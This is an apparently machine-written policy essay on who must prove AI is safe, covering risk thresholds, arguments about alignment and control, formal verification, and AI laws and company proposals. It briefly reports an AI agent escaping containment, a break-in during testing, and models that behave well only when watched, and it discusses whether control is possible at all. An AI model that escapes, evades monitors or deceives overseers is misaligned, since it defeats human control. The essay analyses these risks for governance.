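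The last row covers the case where a restriction is also hard to reverse. *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* warns that the effects of regulating AI may be impossible to undo. Some opponents of a worldwide pause go further and fear that the institutions needed to enforce it could lead to permanent tyranny. If such tyranny were as bad as the catastrophe and about as likely, a pause would gain nothing. But these opponents would then have to support their own probability of tyranny, which has no better record behind it than the probability of losing control of AI.

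Competition also raises the threshold. Suppose a rival is 90% likely to release an equally dangerous system even if a careful company waits. Waiting then prevents only a tenth of the loss. In the third row, the effective L falls from 20 to 2, and the threshold rises from 4.8% to 33%. A commenter on *Reframing the burden of proof* raised this worry about strict rules. The worry is much weaker if the rules also bind the rivals.

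The table helps separate disagreements about p from disagreements about how bad each mistake would be. It can't be used to estimate p. Two people who agree on every loss may still reach opposite decisions in the fourth row, because one thinks the chance is one in 1,000 and the other one in 100,000, and no test could distinguish between those probabilities.

### What a state owes the people it restricts

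Narayanan and Kapoor think a government needs more than a calculation showing that total gains exceed total losses. They start from the liberal democratic principle that the state shouldn't limit people's freedom based on controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. They think a policymaker who acts on a probability must be able to explain it to the public, and that nobody can do this for the probability of extinction from AI. Explanation matters most when a policy imposes heavy burdens and some people bear much more of them than others. Their example is a restriction on open models, which anyone can download. Companies and individuals who would benefit from such models would have to give them up because of a speculative future risk.

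The principle limits only what a state may do. Narayanan and Kapoor say forecasts may still help companies and other private decision-makers, so a developer can't use their argument as an excuse not to produce evidence.

People exposed to a risk can also appeal to something like this principle. If a company releases a system that might cause a disaster, it acts on the belief that the system is safe enough, and reasonable people can reject that belief too. Liberals usually answer that state coercion needs a special justification that private action doesn't. This answer is more convincing when the risks of an activity fall mainly on those who choose it than when the activity endangers everybody.

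The legitimacy argument is strongest against burdensome restrictions that depend on a disputed forecast. A government that banned a model because the risk of extinction is 10% would have to defend that figure. To require a developer to test its containment, the government would need to show only that such systems sometimes escape, which anyone can check against the record.

### "We should not" and "it will go wrong"

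People who want proof of safety before anyone builds powerful AI may be making a normative claim, that building it without proof, or something close to proof, would be irresponsible. Or they may be making an empirical claim, that disaster is nearly certain without proof.

Someone can hold the normative claim without the empirical one. If the chance of an irreversible catastrophe is 1%, waiting is the right choice according to the table, even though there is a 99% chance that nothing would go wrong. Passengers would likewise refuse to board an uninspected aircraft even if they didn't believe it would crash.

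The empirical claim needs its own evidence, and the lack of a safety proof provides very little. Suppose a system has a 10% chance of being dangerous. Suppose also that no dangerous system has a proof of safety, but that 99% of safe systems lack one too, because such proofs are so hard to produce. Learning that this system has no proof then raises the chance that it is dangerous only from 10% to 10.1%.

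Supporters of the empirical claim argue more directly that a very powerful AI would change the world so much that the result could hardly be neutral. They add that, because human values are complicated, most of the possible changes would be terrible, and only a proof could rule out all the terrible ones. This would be fairly convincing if developers had to write down a goal once and give it to a machine that pursued it perfectly. But developers train systems in stages, observe what they do and correct them, so the result isn't a random draw from all possible outcomes.

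How well correction works depends partly on whether small failures come before large ones. Some researchers expect that anything that could cause a catastrophe would first cause smaller failures, which people would notice, study and fix. Others expect some problems to appear only in very capable systems. For example, a video service might reward its software for clicks because clicks roughly track what viewers enjoy. Weak software recommends better videos, while stronger software may learn to get more clicks by making viewers compulsive.

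Even if the warnings come, people may treat only the symptom. After the escape in September 2026, OpenAI added network blocks that close off the route the agent took, but they don't by themselves change whatever led the agent to take it. Either side would need evidence rather than definitions to settle this, and that evidence would have to come from tracking whether a failure that developers thought they had fixed returns in a stronger model.

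The normative claim can also be correct but have little effect. One researcher who found it reasonable thought that companies would almost certainly deploy powerful AI with less assurance than anyone would want, and that the useful question was which work would reduce the risk most in the meantime. The claim matters much more to someone who can stop a project or change the law.

### Soares's argument from poor understanding

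Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), argues that AI developers have stopped trying to understand minds and now just train enormous networks on enormous amounts of data. In *AI as a science, and three obstacles to alignment strategies*, he predicts that research into how these networks work will reveal "an incredible mess". Untangling the mess would help people direct an AI at a chosen goal. But a tangled system is probably also inefficient and prone to mistakes, so the knowledge needed for safety would make the AI more capable and therefore more dangerous.

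A commenter replied that these may be different kinds of understanding. Engineers would need to know a network's workings in fine detail to rewrite it as an efficient machine. But they might need only reliable facts about its large-scale behaviour to be confident that it behaves well in new situations, much as an aircraft designer can calculate lift without following every molecule of air. Nobody has yet found such facts for advanced AI, so this is a possible solution that hasn't been shown to work.

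Soares also expects trained systems to care about odd things that were merely correlated with reward in training. He compares this to evolution, which selected humans for having descendants but produced humans who love ice cream. Critics say that learning within a lifetime is a better analogy, and a less alarming one, because a person learns to like ice cream by eating and enjoying it. His defenders answer that the comparison needs to show only that selecting for something doesn't reliably produce a mind that wants it.

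A related argument is that misalignment is likely because very many different networks could pass the same tests, and most of them might behave badly elsewhere. But training tends to produce simple solutions, so some of these networks are more likely than others. Suppose 1,000 kinds of network would pass, and only one is safe. If all are equally likely, the chance of getting the safe one is 0.1%. If training is a million times more likely to produce the safe one than each of the others, the chance is 99.9%. If a dangerous one has that advantage instead, the chance of getting the safe one is about one in a million. Counting alone therefore can't establish that misalignment is likely. To argue from simplicity that it is unlikely, someone would have to show that the simple solution is also the safe one.

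Ignorance about how AI works makes confident predictions of either disaster or safety harder to defend, but it does support caution. Defenders of Soares's position compare alignment with computer security, where the owner of a system has to show that there is no way in, while an attacker needs to find only one. If the stakes are as high as in the fourth row of the table, "nobody understands this well enough to trust it" is a sufficient reason to wait. The stronger conclusion that "it will almost certainly kill everyone" depends on Soares's claims about what training produces, which need evidence of their own.

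In *AGI Ruin*, MIRI's founder Eliezer Yudkowsky says explicitly that he is listing problems that people are not on course to solve in time, "on the first critical try". He doesn't claim that anything is impossible in principle. More time or better research could make such a forecast wrong.

### Claims that control is impossible

Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, makes the stronger claim that humans cannot fully control an AI much more capable than themselves. He also points out that computer scientists normally check whether a problem can be solved before they spend resources on it, and says nobody has shown that advanced AI can be controlled.

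One of his examples is the order "Disobey!" A system disobeys whether it follows this order or ignores it, so no system can obey every possible order. This is correct, but nobody needs an AI that obeys contradictory orders. A useful impossibility result would have to show that people can't have the control they need to stay safe.

Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2021) give a more formal argument in *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained*. Suppose a checker could examine any program and always determine correctly whether it will harm people. One could then take a harmless program and write a new one that runs it to the end and then does something harmful. The new program would do harm only if the original finished, so the checker could be used to determine whether any program will ever finish. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no method can do this for every program, so such a checker can't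 exist.

The proof applies to a checker that gives the right answer for every program. A more cautious checker could still approve only the programs it can prove safe and reject the rest, including some that are safe. This would put the burden of proof on designers, who would have to write programs simple enough to pass. People have done this for small systems. In 2009, researchers finished a proof that the code of seL4, the core of an operating system, meets its specification. Whether designers could do the same for an advanced AI is a practical question that Turing's result doesn't answer.

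The critic in the exchange about safety research made a different argument, based on evolution. A self-maintaining AI would have a huge number of parts, which would affect their surroundings in countless ways. Effects that help the parts survive or multiply would accumulate, and the AI's control system could detect and correct only a small share of them. Eventually, the surroundings would suit machines rather than people.

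An opponent answered that whether a control system keeps up with what it manages depends on the system and its world, and that it is easy to construct a simple world in which control succeeds. To show that control must fail in the real world, someone would have to compare how much control is achievable with how much is needed. The argument's defenders agree that it still needs to be stated formally.

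Critics who call control impossible take on a heavier burden of proof than they need. If an irreversible catastrophe is plausible, they can justify waiting just by pointing out that nobody has shown control to be possible. Proof of impossibility would matter for deciding whether to give up on alignment research for good.

### Guaranteed safe AI

Some researchers have tried to say what would meet the designers' burden. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, propose an approach with three components:

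- A world model is a mathematical description of how the AI's actions affect the world around it.
- A safety specification states, also in mathematics, which effects are acceptable.
- A verifier supplies a proof, which others can check, that the AI meets the specification according to the world model. If certainty is out of reach, the verifier can instead prove a limit on the probability of failure.

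In a small invented example, an AI designs a controller that balances electricity supply and demand. In the world model, demand never changes by more than 5 megawatts in a minute, and the controller can correct up to 8 megawatts in a minute. The specification requires that the gap between supply and demand never exceed 10 megawatts. If the gap is at most 5 megawatts at the start of a minute, the controller can remove all of it, and the next change in demand can create a new gap of at most 5. The same is true of every later minute, so the gap never exceeds 5 megawatts.

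This proof covers an unlimited period, which no amount of testing could do. Nobody has to understand the AI that designed the controller, because the verifier examines only the controller. A dishonest AI would struggle to get a bad proof accepted by a good checker, since checking a formal proof is mechanical and a fairly small program can do it. This avoids part of the difficulty that Soares describes.

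But the proof is only about the model. If a power line fails and demand jumps by 30 megawatts, the lights go out even though the mathematics is still correct. In the formula that Ord and colleagues used for colliders, a valid proof reduces the chance of disaster to zero if its assumptions are sound, so all the remaining risk comes from the chance that they are not.

Andrew Dickson makes this objection in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024). He argues that proofs give strong guarantees about symbols, such as computer code, but that the AI threats people fear most involve physical and human systems too complicated to model in enough detail. To prove that a new molecule is harmless, for instance, someone would need an accurate model of the human body. Even with good equations, nobody could measure the starting conditions precisely enough.

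Defenders can answer that an imperfect model may still include a safety margin. The electricity model could allow for sudden jumps of 50 megawatts, and operators could watch for conditions outside its assumptions and switch to a simpler backup controller if they occur. This works if there is a safe state to fall back on and enough time to reach it. This approach also makes the assumptions public, so critics can challenge them, as they did with those of WASH-1400.

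The specification may be even harder to write for a general-purpose assistant. Engineers can specify an acceptable gap in megawatts, but nobody can yet define mathematically which advice is good for the person who receives it. Any mistake in translating "beneficial" into symbols would carry over into the proof. Narrower specifications, such as that a program never sends data outside a certain network, are easier to get right but leave out most possible harms.

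Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency has put £59 million into a programme on this approach, with Dalrymple as its first director. Much of the measured progress concerns the verifier. In *A benchmark for vericoding*, Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues (2025) gave language models thousands of formal specifications and asked for programs with proofs of correctness. The models solved 82% of the tasks in Dafny, a programming language designed for such proofs, and 27% of those in Lean, which is more demanding.

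If AI can write proofs cheaply, designers will find it much easier to meet a burden of proof for software with a precise specification, including some software that contains AI models. In these programming tasks, however, someone had already written the specification, and the world model had to cover only the program and its inputs. For an AI that gives medical advice or runs a company, designers would still have to show that the world model and the specification are right, which a verifier cannot establish.

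## Laws and proposals: what developers must demonstrate, and to whom

Legislatures can settle who has the burden of proof. The AI laws passed so far make developers produce most of the evidence. These laws include numerical thresholds for a model's computing power, a developer's revenue and the size of a disaster, but not for the maximum acceptable probability of a disaster, which developers mostly set themselves.

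### The stricter example of drugs

A company that wants to test a new drug on people in the United States first sends the FDA its laboratory and animal data and a plan for the trial. The trial can begin after 30 days unless the agency objects. To sell the drug, the company needs the agency's approval. The company supplies the evidence at both stages, but only the sale has to wait for the agency to act.

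The FDA's standard for effectiveness is partly numerical. The agency has traditionally wanted two trials, each with a result so favourable that a useless drug would produce it by luck only about one time in 40. A useless drug would pass both about one time in 1,600. The FDA sets no fixed figure for safety, because it weighs side effects against benefits and accepts far more harm from a cancer drug than from a headache pill.

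Trials also miss rare harms. If none of 3,000 patients suffers a particular side effect, the 3/n rule shows only that it probably affects fewer than one patient in 1,000. Companies therefore have to keep reporting side effects after approval.

AI regulators could copy the two stages more easily than the drug trials. Ordinary users testing an AI model are a poor sample of attackers, unlike trial patients, who are a reasonable sample of later patients. Drug trials also often take years, which is longer than many AI models stay in use.

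### California's failed attempt

In February 2024, State Senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 in California. Its early text required the developer of a very large model to consider, before training, whether it could make a "positive safety determination". The developer could make one only if it could reasonably exclude the possibility that the model would have, or come close to having, a hazardous capability, such as making it much easier to build a biological weapon. The developer had to include a safety margin and allow for changes that other people might later make to the model.

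This resembles the "cannot rule out" rule in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. Developers that could rule out the danger were exempt from most of the bill's other duties. Other developers could still train their models, but had to protect them from theft, be able to shut them down, and withhold their release if an unreasonable risk remained. They also had to certify their compliance each year under penalty of perjury.

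Lawmakers later dropped the determination and replaced a duty to give "reasonable assurance" against critical harm with a duty to take "reasonable care". The new duty concerned the developer's conduct, which a court can compare with what other careful companies do, rather than the outcome, which nobody could predict with much confidence. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill anyway in September 2024, objecting that it singled out the largest models even though smaller ones could be just as dangerous.

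### Disclosure in California and New York

After the veto, Newsom convened a group of experts, and Wiener based a new bill, SB 53, on their report. An analysis for the California State Assembly describes the bill's approach as "very light-touch". Mayer Brown's *California Enacts SB-53, Creating New Requirements for Developers of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) lists four main duties for developers: publishing a framework for managing catastrophic risk, publishing a report before offering a new model to others, sending risk assessments to the state's emergency office, and reporting critical safety incidents. The full set applies only to developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue.

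The law defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material" risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. It doesn't specify how probable a risk must be to count as "material". According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025), the aim is greater transparency in how developers define and assess their thresholds. A developer could therefore choose a lax threshold, apply it faithfully and still comply with the law.

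A developer violates SB 53 if it publishes one framework and follows another, or if it makes a materially false statement about the risk. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation. The law requires developers to supply information, but it doesn't let any official stop a release because the developer's safety argument is weak. Anyone who wants to block a model has to prove their case under some other law.

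New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, ended up close to California's law. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 would have prohibited developers from deploying a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but later amendments removed the prohibition. New York adds an oversight office in its Department of Financial Services and requires developers to report incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days for most incidents in California. The maximum fine for a repeat violation is $3 million.

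Illinois's SB 315 provides for audits, which can address a weakness of self-reporting because an auditor with enough access can check whether a developer ran the tests it described. To judge whether the developer's risk threshold is low enough, the auditor also needs a standard set by someone other than the developer.

### The EU's rules

The EU's AI Act gives regulators more power over the model itself. Its strictest rules for general-purpose AI cover models with "systemic risk", which it presumes to include any model trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations. A developer can challenge the presumption with "sufficiently substantiated arguments", and the European Commission decides whether to accept them. The amount of computation is a crude measure of danger, but a developer can calculate it fairly accurately, which nobody can do for the probability of a catastrophe.

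Developers of these models must evaluate them and reduce the risks. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) sets out one way to do this. Signing it is voluntary, but companies that don't sign must still show the Commission that they comply by other means. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes the code as a minimum standard of practice.

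Under the safety chapter, signatories estimate how likely and how severe each systemic risk is, but the estimate can be in numbers, in words such as "moderate", or both. They also sort models into risk tiers, based mainly on what the models can do. ArtificialIntelligenceAct.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* notes that the tiers have built-in safety margins. For example, a company that would consider a model unsafe once it could complete a certain cyber attack might add safeguards when the model can complete half the steps, in case tests underestimate the model.

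The Code, as reproduced by ArtificialIntelligenceAct.eu, also requires signatories to set and justify their own criteria for acceptable risk and use them to decide whether to proceed. Two companies could justify very different limits, because the Code sets no common maximum.

According to BCLP's *The EU's General Purpose AI Code of Practice*, signatories must give the Commission's AI Office a risk report before putting a model on the market. They don't have to wait for the office to approve it. This is therefore closer to American drug law in 1938 than in 1962, except that the regulator has no fixed period in which to object. The Commission can later demand documents, test the model, and order the developer to restrict or withdraw it. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with €10 billion in revenue, the maximum would be €300 million,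 far more than a single violation would cost in California.

Companies have begun to write separate documents for these laws. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) published a Frontier Governance Framework to meet both SB 53 and the EU Code, but it still uses its Preparedness Framework to manage its most serious risks. Anthropic also wrote a compliance framework for SB 53 alongside its own policy. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz takes this as evidence that a company will make one submission for the law and a different one "for real" if it needs to. Regulators learn little from a separate legal document if the company bases its decisions on another one, though the legal document isn't necessarily misleading.

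### Limits set by a regulator

*Affirmative safety* proposes that regulators, not developers, decide how much risk is acceptable. The regulator lists the kinds of disaster that concern it and sets a maximum probability for each. The developer must then show that its activities keep the risk below that maximum before it can build or deploy the system. The paper gives these examples, which are only illustrations:

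| Outcome | Example limit |
|---|---|
| AI-enabled biological weapons become a major global threat | 1 in 100,000 |
| AI systems escape human control on a wide scale | 1 in 100,000 |
| AI causes a large increase in discrimination | 1 in 10,000 |
| Automation causes an unexpected economic shock | 1 in 1,000 |

A real limit would also need to state what period it covers and whether it applies to one developer or to the whole industry. If ten developers each have a one in 100,000 chance of causing a disaster each year, and the risks are independent, the chance of at least one disaster over ten years is about one in 1,000.

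To show that it meets the limits, a developer could submit evidence about a model's behaviour, internal workings and training, and about the company's security and emergency plans. In one suggested test, the developer examines perhaps 100 models, some of which follow instructions only when they infer that they are being watched. All of them give the same answers in the test, so the developer has to find the deceptive ones by examining their internal workings. Finding them would be stronger evidence than a clean test record, which a deceptive model could also have. But models that researchers made deceptive on purpose may be easier to spot than one that became deceptive by accident.

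Even strong evidence of this kind doesn't establish a figure of one in 100,000. As with the drug trials, 3,000 successes in a row would only support an upper bound of about one in 1,000 on the method's failure rate. To turn that bound into the chance that humans lose control, someone would still have to estimate how often real models are deceptive and what they would do.

In Seoul in May 2024, sixteen AI companies promised to define thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable unless reduced. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), by Raman, Madkour and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, starts from that promise and compares thresholds based on computing power, capability and risk. Raman and colleagues point out that estimates for new or rare catastrophes may produce only a very broad range instead of a clear line.

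Raman and colleagues want "good, not perfect" thresholds soon, rather than better ones after harm has happened. They recommend wide safety margins, written descriptions of harms alongside the numbers, and comparison with a base case. The base case matters because a model that explains a dangerous procedure adds little risk if people can easily find the same explanation elsewhere. Their recommendations also cover harms that build up gradually, such as discrimination against large numbers of people. A capability threshold would miss many of these harms because they don't require a model to have any unusual ability.

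### Can a regulator enforce a probability?

Suppose a regulator sets a limit of one in 100,000 a year. A developer's central estimate is one in a million, but it is 90% confident only that the true figure is within a factor of 100 either way. Whether it passes depends on which figure the regulator compares with the limit. If the errors follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, the results are:

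| Figure used | Value | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Median | 1 in 1 million | Passes by a factor of 10 |
| Average | About 1 in 20,000 | Fails by a factor of 5 |
| 95th percentile | 1 in 10,000 | Fails by a factor of 10 |

The average is much higher than the median because of the small chance that the risk is very large. NRC guidance generally uses the average when comparing a reactor's calculated risk with a limit. If an AI law required only a risk "below one in 100,000", the developer could choose between the average and the median, and would probably pick the median.

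Using the average or the 95th percentile, though, rewards a developer for claiming to know more than it does. If this developer reported an uncertainty of a factor of 10 instead of 100, its average would fall to about one in 380,000 and it would pass, while a more candid competitor with the same model would fail. The developer could get such a narrow range just by treating related errors as independent, as the bow-tie modellers did.

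Governments can prevent some of this by prescribing the calculation. Dutch rules have kept homes out of areas where a person's calculated risk of death from a nearby chemical plant exceeds one in a million a year. Officials prescribe the software and many of the inputs, so two consultants should get similar answers. The limit is enforceable even though the true risk may be several times higher or lower. Records of leaking tanks and broken pipes give the prescribed inputs some basis, but officials would have no comparable records for prescribing the chance that an AI model evades its overseers.

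The NRC avoids most of the problem for reactors by treating its figure of one core-damage accident in 10,000 reactor-years as a goal, not a legal limit. Inspectors mainly enforce rules about equipment, tests and procedures. An AI regulator could also use rough estimates to decide which safeguards matter most, then set requirements that people can check. A court can establish whether a developer is able to stop a training run within a minute, but not whether the risk was one in 100,000 or one in 10,000. But a developer could meet every requirement and still pose too much risk if the estimates behind them were wrong.

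A numerical limit could still identify extreme cases. *Affirmative safety* quotes Anthropic's Dario Amodei, who in 2023 put the chance of a civilisation-scale catastrophe from AI at about 10% to 25%. The low end is 10,000 times the paper's example limit for loss of control. His figure covered the whole industry and was no better supported than other forecasts of this kind. But a developer whose own leaders believed the risk from its models was close to that high could hardly claim to be below the limit, however uncertain the estimate.

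### Two proposals on one day

On 30 November 2026, Amodei and OpenAI each published proposals for stricter rules. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) says he thinks the risk of disaster depends on how people build and govern AI, and is not a fixed probability like the roll of dice. He thinks the right choices can make the risk "very small", though he does not say how small.

Amodei, Anthropic's CEO, wants companies to assess the risks whenever they start training a frontier model or using one internally. Government agencies, or testers they license, would then test the models. Evaluators inside each company would have roughly the same access as employees. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, quotes Amodei as saying that the government should be able to block both releases and internal training or use if they present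 "an unacceptable risk to the public". The government would have to follow a defined procedure, to avoid arbitrary or secret decisions.

This is broader than what he asked for in June. Tech Newsday's *Anthropic says government should be able to halt catastrophic AI deployments* quotes him calling for a power to block deployment, and reports that he wanted to limit it to four kinds of risk. A power over deployment alone would not have prevented the Hugging Face break-in, which happened during a test. Anthropic's position has also changed considerably since 2025, when the company supported SB 53 because the bill relied on disclosure instead of the "prescriptive technical mandates" in SB 1047.

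Amodei's other two principles are to slow AI improvement across the industry and to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system builds a better successor without human involvement. According to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Delays New AI Model Training To Boost Safety and Security*, anyone would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more capable model to improve future models. Anthropic already waits 14 days. A waiting period is easy to enforce because checking a date doesn't require estimating risk. It gives people time to find problems, but doesn't require them to show that there are none.

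OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* proposes that companies demonstrate "sufficient safeguards" before they cross each of a series of capability thresholds. For the first threshold, they would mainly have to show that people can still monitor the model. OpenAI also wants limits on how far even perfectly aligned AI can exceed human intelligence, because people may be unable to control something they can't understand.

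OpenAI would set the thresholds partly by perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. Lower perplexity means better prediction. Suppose a model gives probabilities of 1/4 and 1/16 to the two words that actually come next in a text. The geometric mean is 1/8, and the perplexity is its reciprocal, 8, as if the model were choosing among eight equally likely words.

This number is hard to compare between models because they divide text into pieces differently. If one model treats a word as a single piece and gives it a probability of 1/100, its perplexity for that word is 100. If another divides the word into two pieces and gives each a probability of 1/10, its perplexity is 10, though both models gave the whole word the same probability. Infocom, citing TechCrunch, reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, accepts that the values are hard to compare between companies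 and don't reflect improvements from step-by-step reasoning, so a model could become much more capable without crossing a threshold. OpenAI calculates its published values with internal code, and outsiders can't verify them.

OpenAI's proposal puts the burden of proof on developers and makes waiting the default, but it doesn't specify who would decide whether the safeguards are sufficient. Amodei's proposal gives the government that role. But if the government can block only models that present an unacceptable risk, it may have to prove the danger, and a model with inconclusive test results could go ahead. Amodei comes closer to OpenAI's default in a passage quoted by Deutscher (2026) in *Dario Amodei outlines AI policy suggestions, Anthropic’s internal safety efforts*, where he says the government should block models that reach certain capability thresholds "without corresponding improvements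 in safety and security".

Developers supply evidence under all the rules and proposals in this table:

| Rule or proposal | Probability required? | Standard | Who checks | If the evidence falls short |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and Code | No, words are enough | Risk is acceptable by criteria the developer sets and justifies | The Commission's AI Office | Developer must not proceed; Commission can restrict the model and impose fines |
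| California's SB 53 | No | Truthful disclosure, and following one's own framework | Emergency office receives reports; attorney general enforces | Fines, but no power to block |
| New York's RAISE Act | No | Similar to California's | Financial services department and attorney general | Fines, but no power to block |
| SB 1047, early text (never law) | No | Developer can "reasonably exclude" a hazardous capability | Developer, which certifies compliance to the state | More safeguards, and no release if an unreasonable risk remains |
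| US drug approval | For effectiveness, in the statistics of the trials | Well-controlled trials, and benefits that outweigh the harms | FDA | No sale |
| *Affirmative safety* | Regulator sets one as the limit | Risk is below the limit | Regulator | No development or deployment |
| OpenAI's proposal | No | "Sufficient safeguards" | Not specified | No progress beyond the threshold |
| Amodei's proposal | No | No "unacceptable risk" | Government, licensed testers and evaluators inside the company | Government can block training, internal use or release |

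Neither proposal is close to becoming law. Democrats take control of both houses of Congress in January 2027, but an academic Stanton interviewed expects President Trump's administration to veto any regulation they pass. Altman called OpenAI's plan "a high-level idea" whose details will matter a lot, according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026).

### Cost, large firms and open models

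Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded the AI video company Argil, thinks Amodei's plan would let today's leading companies write the rules and keep others out, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). Compliance costs give this objection some force. If compliance cost $10 million a year, a company with $500 million in revenue would spend 2% of it on the rules, compared with 0.02% for a company with $50 billion.

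Lawmakers can exempt small companies, as California does for most of SB 53's duties. A company like Argil would also face few of these duties unless it trained a frontier model. A company with little revenue can still train a dangerous model, though, so an exemption based on revenue protects competition but somewhat reduces safety. A government could instead base the duties on a model's capabilities and pay for some of the tests itself.

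The leading companies also benefit from rules that match what they already do. Anthropic has a waiting period and evaluators inside the company, and OpenAI proposes a measure it has just started to publish, so legislators have good reason not to copy either plan unchanged. But Amodei's waiting period would set the leaders back most. Freedom Bunker reports his view that leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, so a 90-day wait could use up much of a leader's advantage.

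Chinese companies would not have to follow an American waiting period. To address this, Amodei proposes restricting exports of chips and chip-making equipment, keeping Chinese companies out of foreign data centres, and protecting models from theft. If these measures worked poorly, waiting would have greater downsides than he assumes.

Le Pogam also objects that Amodei plans for aligning AI but not for aligning the officials who could shut it down. Officials can be too cautious, since the public blames them for a disaster they allowed but seldom notices the benefits they delayed. They could also favour companies with political connections. Published reasons, deadlines and a right of appeal would help, and Amodei's demand for a defined procedure partly addresses these problems. Mowshowitz supports independent audits but has the opposite worry, that they will be too weak, because a company that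 wants to game a risk report probably can.

Once people have downloaded an open model, its developer can't monitor them, ban them or repair a safeguard, and they can retrain the model to remove its refusals. The developer therefore can't show that the safeguards will stay in place, which the safety case for misuse requires. A rule requiring developers to show this for every model would in effect ban open release.

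Developers could still release open models by showing that the models lack the dangerous ability, even after someone has retrained them. They could also show that a model adds little to what people can do with existing ones. Most small models would probably pass such tests. The most capable ones might not, and their developers would then have to offer them only as a hosted service. The developers could then repair safeguards, but outside researchers would have less freedom to examine the models. A mistaken approval also does more harm for an open model, because a regulator can order a company to shut down a service but can't recall copies that people have downloaded.
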